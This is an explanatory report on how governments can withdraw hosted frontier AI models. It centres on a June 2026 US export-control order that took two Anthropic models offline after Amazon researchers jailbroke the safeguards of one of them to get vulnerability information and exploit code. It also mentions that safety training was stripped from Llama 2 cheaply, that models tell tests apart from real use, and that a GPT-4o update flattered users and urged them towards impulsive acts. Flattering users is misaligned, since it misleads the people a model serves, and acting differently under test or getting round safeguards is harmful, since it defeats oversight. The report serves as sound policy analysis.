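# Government control of powerful AI and the cost to innovation: which regulatory tools fit a model that can be withdrawn at short notice

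## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model, and what tools do governments have?

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or narrowing access to it after its release. The provider may choose to do this, or a government may order it. The subject matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer questions at an expert's level and work through long tasks on a computer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it by no longer answering requests, whereas a drug company has to recover a faulty medicine from pharmacies and people's homes. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how an order from the US government in June 2026 led the company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for everyone within hours. Governments now have to decide whether to require approval before a model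 is released, rely on a power to suspend it afterwards, or combine the two.

### How a model reaches its users

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn a question into an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so whether a withdrawal can succeed depends on who has a copy.

The copies of a hosted model stay on servers run by the provider or a cloud company. People use the model through an app, or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. They receive only the model's replies, so the provider can withdraw the model by shutting off access, without recovering any copies from users.

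Cloud resellers complicate this a little. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through an AWS service. The service's manual page, *Data protection*, explains that Amazon copies each provider's software into accounts that Amazon staff run and the provider cannot enter. Taking a model off the service therefore presumably requires Amazon to act too. Restoring one seems to require the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a date for the model's return to the company's own apps, but promised only a quick return, with no date, on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

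An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from no outside access to publication of the model's weights, data and code. The provider's control ends at the fifth level, the first at which outsiders can download the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's files, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it or pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer gives up once a model can be downloaded, including the ability to watch for misuse, cut people off and update the safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks). Safeguards on downloaded models are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite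 an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Open weights still have large benefits. People adapt these models to languages that big companies neglect, run them on their own machines to keep data private, and study them without asking permission. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones. Since nobody can undo a release, the decisions before it matter more, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes one cautious approach, which is to open access in stages and watch what people do at each stage.

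Theft could put a hosted model in the same position. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Forms of withdrawal, from mildest to strongest

Full shutdown is the bluntest form of withdrawal. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many alternatives for companies that discover a danger after releasing a model.

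The mildest option is to block certain requests. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that check each exchange, alongside its model Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Most work can carry on, though Anthropic concedes that its filter also catches harmless coding requests. Some prompts, known as jailbreaks, also get past a model's safeguards. A provider can go further and limit the model's use, by allowing fewer prompts per hour or cutting off its access to outside tools.

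A stronger measure is to limit who can use the model. The provider can ban individuals or allow only approved customers. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. An approved list can also preserve access for essential services. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical incident in which a company restricts its model for the public but leaves emergency services and energy firms connected.

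The provider can also return everyone to an older model, which removes both the new fault and the new abilities. Or it can block the service in one country, usually based on each request's internet address. An address gives a user's rough location but not their nationality. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it had no reliable way to tell who was a foreign national.

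O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between degrees of full shutdown: pulling a model from the market, cutting the power to its machines, destroying the model, and barring its return until an independent reviewer agrees. Of these, only destruction is final. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products had come to depend on them.

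The EU's AI Act defines some of these words more narrowly. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "withdrawal" means keeping an AI system still in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" means getting back or disabling a system that organisations already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's voluntary withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it softened the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing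 instructions the model receives with each conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to remove it. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the new version. Both sides of the argument over regulation can use this case, because the checks before release missed the problem, while the remedy after release worked, but only after the public had used the faulty model over a weekend.

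*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the rollback with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

### The tools, by when they act

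A government can control a model before release, by deciding whether and on what terms it comes out, or after release, when people already use it.

| Tool | When it acts | Who decides | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Before or after release | The company decides on release | The company must supply information; nobody has to prove the model safe |
| Voluntary testing | Usually before release | The company | Nobody; the testers report what they find |
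| Licensing | Before release, sometimes before training | The regulator | The company must show that the model is safe enough |
| Conditional release | At release | The regulator, or the company at a government's request | The company must show that it meets the conditions |
| Suspension order | After release | The government | The government must show grounds, to whatever standard the law sets; the company must then meet the conditions for return |
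| Recall | After release | The regulator | The regulator must show that taking the model out of use is justified |
| Liability | After harm | A court | Normally the injured person must prove the harm and the company's responsibility for it |

Disclosure is the lightest of these tools. The European Commission's *Article 91* page explains that the Commission may request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. The model stays on sale in the meantime.

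Testing goes further, because outsiders examine the model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that invites companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which developers must submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, because CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

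Licensing puts the burden of proof on the firm. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls it "approval regulation" and defines it as a scheme in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. US regulators approve new aircraft types and new drugs this way. When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, licensing keeps the model off the market, whereas a suspension power leaves it on the market until the government can make its case.

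Conditional release lies in between. OpenAI first gave its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Center argues that such requests amount to licensing when a company has just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a similar change in China, where a light registration requirement became a veto once officials began to withhold approval. What happens to a company that refuses is therefore a better guide to a tool's force than the tool's legal name.

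A suspension order stops a released model, in whole or in part, until the provider meets certain conditions. It may rest on an emergency power, which lets a government act at once by shortening or postponing the usual procedure. The US order of June 2026 instead used export control, which keeps certain goods, software or technology from foreign countries or foreign persons without a licence. The EU's process is more deliberate. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate", and it may open a structured dialogue first. A recall can make open-weight files harder to find, but it cannot remove private copies.

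Liability comes last, and it works partly by giving companies that expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it. That incentive weakens if the harm could cost more than everything the company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this problem "judgment-proofness" and examines whether frontier AI companies suffer from it.

### The central disagreement

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments and companies have shifted their positions on regulation while facing this dilemma. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, and the US federal government later opposed state rules on frontier AI for fear of overregulation.

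People who want control before release fear that later measures come too late. Switching off a model does not undo the help it has already given an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that automated systems can fail faster than people respond. They also doubt that companies will readily withdraw a model, since doing so loses them money and may send customers to a less careful competitor. Lawsuits come even later, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports the view of several legal scholars that rules made in advance can prevent harms for which a court could only award compensation. The developer also knows far more about its model than any official, so on this view it is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer.

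Their opponents answer that requiring approval in advance is certain to stop useful work, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never occur. Approval may not prevent that harm anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a regulator could delay a good model for months and still approve a dangerous one. Approval also gives officials power over companies that cannot earn anything without it, and the James Madison Institute expects governments to extract concessions in return. In a statement quoted by the law firm Haug Partners, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would leave most illegal conduct to be policed after the fact. Hosting strengthens the case against advance approval,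 because a regulator with the right powers can still have a bad model switched off after its release.

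## What happened when the US government forced two Claude models offline in June 2026?

The order reached Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were offline that night, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1. The US government had never used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model in wide public use (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Most accounts rely on unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, and the two groups contradict each other on several points.

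### Before the release

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic challenged in court.

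A second quarrel concerned Mythos, a model Anthropic had launched in April. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic kept it from the public. Under a programme called Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms so they could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), about 40 more US companies then joined, and the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials it had added roughly 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China.

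The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls at that point, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked the firm's access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, part of the government wanted export controls before anyone at Amazon had found a fault.

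According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 at twice the price of Opus 4.8, a model it had launched only weeks earlier. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using abilities in Fable 5 that it considered dangerous, and it had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

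Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. Administration officials told Axios that the company failed to honour the executive order on AI the president signed on June 2. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a Fox Business report, cites several sources who said Anthropic knew its release would be the order's first test case. Because the order was voluntary, officials had no formal approval to grant or refuse under it, which may be why the two sides left with different ideas of what they had settled.

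### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also rents it computing power. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards and drew out information about software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to him the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies' frontier models.

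It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, and Amazon does not discuss such conversations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business reports that these companies had found the workaround too, but neither outlet names them.

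Accounts of Friday differ on when the conversation began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the government cited a "national security threat", gave no details and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A person close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Amodei spoke to officials that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

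The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. According to Anthropic, the first warning had come a little over four hours earlier.

Americans lost access too because the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, whom Anthropic could not identify. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Whether this covers people who only send prompts to a hosted model is a separate legal question. The definition of a foreign national excludes permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so Anthropic would have had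 to sort its American customers by immigration status immediately. The order also covered the company's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, set out the government's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei declined when the administration asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, the government imposed the controls reluctantly,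 only after this refusal, and wanted to lift them as soon as the company fixed the bypass.

Sacks made a good argument that Anthropic could hardly call a way into Mythos unimportant after lobbying for the model to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Officials told Axios that they saw no similar threat in other companies' models because none had reached Mythos's level of ability. On that view, a bypass that would be tolerable in a weaker model was urgent in Mythos. The government would never have issued the order, according to a person familiar with its thinking, if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Nobody could be sure on Friday how far the technique reached, and a pause would have given both sides time to find out.

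Anthropic replied that it had seen the technique find only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Its June 12 statement said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak. Since every company's safeguards have gaps of this kind, a rule that one gap justifies a recall would stop nearly all new frontier models. The company wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process set by Congress and based on technical facts.

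Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software ask every day, and that a useful model has to answer them. Anthropic gave her the report, so she was not a jointly chosen reviewer, but she is one of the few named people outside the dispute who have read it.

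Sacks says Amodei refused to fix the model or withdraw it. People close to Anthropic deny that the company ever refused to fix anything, but they do not claim that it offered to withdraw the model, and it kept both models running until the letter came. That dispute is therefore only over whether Anthropic was willing to fix the model, and how quickly. The accounts of the bypass itself contradict each other. Fox Business reports that it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while Anthropic says it opened none of the abilities that set that model apart.

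Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with Amazon's finding. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti's source did not explain how the White House had learned of this or which group it was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their conversations about the jailbreak. Another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's promise of a quick return after a repair, because a better filter on Fable 5 would not strengthen the government's own defences.

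Sacks said the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had played no part in the order. But Rozenshtein records that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order by writing that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His reaction made the official denial harder to believe, though it is not evidence that he influenced the decision.

### The comparison tests and the new filter

Anthropic published its fullest technical account on June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for more than two weeks. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's June 12 statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities.

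Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models to find out whether Fable 5 had revealed anything that was not already available. Several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

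The tests are good evidence about what Amazon demonstrated. An attacker who could get the same result from Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5. The tests are weaker evidence about what others might have done with the technique, since strong and weak models will perform alike on any task that is easy enough. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company was assessing its own product and did not publish how often each model succeeded.

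Anthropic's description of its filters helps explain how the two sides could judge the same event so differently. The classifiers on Fable 5 block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of attacks. They also block ambiguous requests and a wide range of probably harmless ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets a request in this margin past the classifier has beaten the safeguard without getting anything dangerous, and Anthropic says Amazon's technique falls into this category. The distinction may not have been obvious to an official who heard on a Thursday night that researchers had broken through the safeguards on a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic had no agreed industry scale of severity to point to. It has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

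Anthropic still changed the model. It worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier filters did. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the model would resist a new one. According to press accounts in mid-June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no company can currently build. If those accounts were accurate, the government accepted much weaker safeguards than it had demanded.

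Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is awkward for the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI and whose secretary had signed the order. But the report of it comes from Anthropic's post, not from CAISI, and the post does not include the date of the judgement. Safeguards can also be very strong overall and still have a gap that deserves urgent repair.

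### How access returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Officials told Axios that the staff would meet the Commerce Department the next day, and that meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser were also planned. By Tuesday the talks had stalled and the controls were still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. Two days later Politico reported that a deal was taking shape.

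The government first eased the restrictions on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company could supply the model to a list of trusted partners without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. In effect, the government now approved employers, so Anthropic did not have to check each user's nationality.

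The model with fewer safeguards came back first, and the one with more stayed offline for everyone. That order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since it could vet a hundred institutions but not the public. Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks and found that appropriate safeguards were in place for these partners. He also kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios could not establish how Anthropic had met the government's concerns (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

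Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Brown that the models no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as an exchange in which Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to DW, Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

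Those terms are loose. Anthropic was more specific about what it would do:

- Before broadly releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas that matter to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with company staff to help them test both.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, hand over new safeguards for independent testing, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
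- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will help to write a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic promised to give officials an earlier and closer look at its models than the voluntary executive order required of anyone, and it promised this to a department that could take the models offline again by letter. The arrangement formally falls short of licensing because Anthropic did not promise to hold back a model until the government approved it.

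Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1. The wider group of Glasswing partners, American and foreign, was still waiting for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed their access. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result an uneasy truce and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to avoid another fight.

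### The official explanation

While the models were down, the government explained itself mostly through Sacks's post and anonymous briefings. Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses of technology in certain countries but did not explain which of those uses the two models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review. Two days later, two House members from each party sent Lutnick the twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether other models had the same ability, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had been able to fix the problem. They wanted answers by June 26.

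Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said this kind of letter did not need such a review.

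Kessler attributed the decision to a judgement about the model itself, whereas Sacks had attributed it to the company's refusal to repair a fault. Both explanations could be true, since officials could have judged the model too risky to spread until the fault was repaired. But Kessler also named CAISI as the place where such assessments happen, which makes it harder to understand Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards. A dated, published evaluation would show whether CAISI had warned of a serious weakness before June 12 or had only looked closely afterwards.

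The public record of mid-July did not include such an evaluation, the evidence behind the suspicion of Chinese access, or any test Commerce would use to decide whether Anthropic had broken its commitments. Kessler told the hearing that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. He expected more rules. When asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

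## Did the US government have the legal power to order the withdrawal?

The Commerce Department had fairly good authority to control who could hold a copy of Anthropic's two models, but much weaker authority over people who only sent prompts to them. Its order of June 12, 2026 covered both groups. No court ruled on whether the order was legal, because Commerce lifted it within three weeks and a customer then dropped its lawsuit.

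### How an "is informed" letter works

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items that need a licence to go to certain countries. Exporters can usually send anything else abroad without a licence, unless they know that it is going to a forbidden user or will be used for a forbidden purpose.

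Adding an item to the list means publishing a rule, which takes time. An "is informed" letter is quicker because BIS privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Many came shortly before a broader public rule.

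Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter's requirement would last until BIS changed or cancelled it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

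The licence requirement had the effect of a suspension order. In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans and applied for licences to serve everyone else. But it could not tell which users were foreign, and under one of the rules Lutnick cited, BIS presumes it will refuse an application.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a military-intelligence rule published on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) page *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence body in certain countries, or serve its purposes. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers a few others, including Iran and North Korea.

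The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation within a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. The forbidden use must involve work such as developing, operating or repairing military items on US control lists. Lutnick did not explain how the models were linked to such work, or why a rule about a few countries justified restrictions on Canadians.

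The government's best answer is the risk of diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account under their real identity. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the order, notes that users can easily disguise their location and that an American could forward a model's replies abroad. R Street argues from this that export controls do not suit a hosted model, but the same problem also helps explain why officials worried about China might restrict access everywhere. Axios reported that Lutnick's June 26 letter, which eased the controls on Mythos 5, also mentioned "diversion risks".

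However, almost any online service carries some risk of diversion, so this reasoning would leave the rule's list of countries with little effect. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

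Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows the Commerce Secretary to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That wording helps the government a good deal because Congress named the method Lutnick used.

However, the power applies to technology that the government has already identified through a process in the same section. The president leads that process with several departments, including Defense, Energy and State, and it must include a public comment period. Officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would limit its spread, and how they would affect American developers.

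There is no public record that either model went through this process, and Anthropic had released both only three days earlier. Government lawyers could argue that interim controls are meant for this situation, and that Commerce asked for comments in 2018 on whether to treat several kinds of AI as emerging technologies. But a request for comments is not a finding, and the statute requires identification first. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler may be right in general that "is informed" letters need no review by other departments, but that does not explain how the government identified the technology under section 4817.

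The process would also have affected which evidence counted. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes a test of incremental risk, based on what a model adds to an adversary's existing options, from a broader test based only on whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the broader test too easily, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Section 4817 is closer to the incremental-risk test, since officials must consider what foreign developers already have. Anthropic's comparison tests, which included a Chinese model, would therefore have been relevant.

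### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both provisions cover only exports and related transfers, so the order's legality depends on what a provider sends its users. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: the model's weights, particular outputs, and any access to the running model.

Export controls apply most easily to the model's weights. Sending a copy to a server abroad looks like an ordinary export, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco inspect the weights could be a deemed export, even though nothing leaves the country. Still, controlling weights would have been fairly new. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended controls to some weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights stay on the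 servers.

It is harder to tell whether the regulations cover a model's outputs. They define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If BIS controls a type of hacking tool, a reply explaining how to build one might count as technology, and the user clearly receives it. Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable, and it matches what officials said they feared.

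This theory does not match Lutnick's letter, though, which restricted the models themselves and did not identify the controlled items they would help anyone make. Harvard Law Review adds that a reply the model has not yet written is at most potential technology. To defend a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous replies, which the two sides disputed.

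That leaves access itself, which is what most users lost. Under *Part 734* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, an export can be an actual shipment or transmission out of the country. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting them inspect an item in a way that reveals it or by passing it on in speech or writing. BIS tightened this definition in 2016. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* explains that someone must actually reveal the controlled information, and that theoretical access is not necessarily enough. A person who asks Fable 5 to correct some code sees the corrected code but not the model's weights, design or source code.

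### The cloud-service precedent

BIS had also been telling cloud companies for years that they were mostly outside these rules. An advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider shipped no goods, software or technology to the customer. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. A company that followed this advice had little reason to collect the information that Anthropic suddenly needed on June 12.

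A 2011 opinion extended this reasoning to deemed exports (DeButts 2014). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the case of a chatbot. BIS found no export of software when customers used a provider's software on the provider's own server without downloading it. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

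The government still has arguments under these opinions. The 2009 customers ran their own programs, which the provider could not see, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and checks each exchange. In 2014 BIS added that "there may be export of technology" when a server sends back results, which fits the theory about outputs. BIS also based each opinion on the facts that one company gave when it asked its question. BIS could decide that a frontier model is different, but it had not published such a decision before the letter.

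### Distillation and published software

Commerce might argue that access to a model can amount to access to its technology, because a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. According to Hoefer, the reported worry about a China-linked group's access to Mythos was that the group might distill it.

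Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so handing over a product does not count as releasing the technology behind it just because someone might reconstruct that technology.

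The comparison works best for foreign nationals inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But a person abroad who distils a hosted model does not receive its object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of prompts, so the risk of it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off someone who sends a few prompts a day.

Another difficulty for the government is that the regulations do not cover published software, meaning software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly invoke this exception. The government could object that Anthropic never published Fable 5, since nobody outside the company could copy it. But that objection relies on a distinction between using a model and possessing it, which Commerce had to blur to call access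 an export. The exception would help Anthropic much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

### The case for the order and the case against

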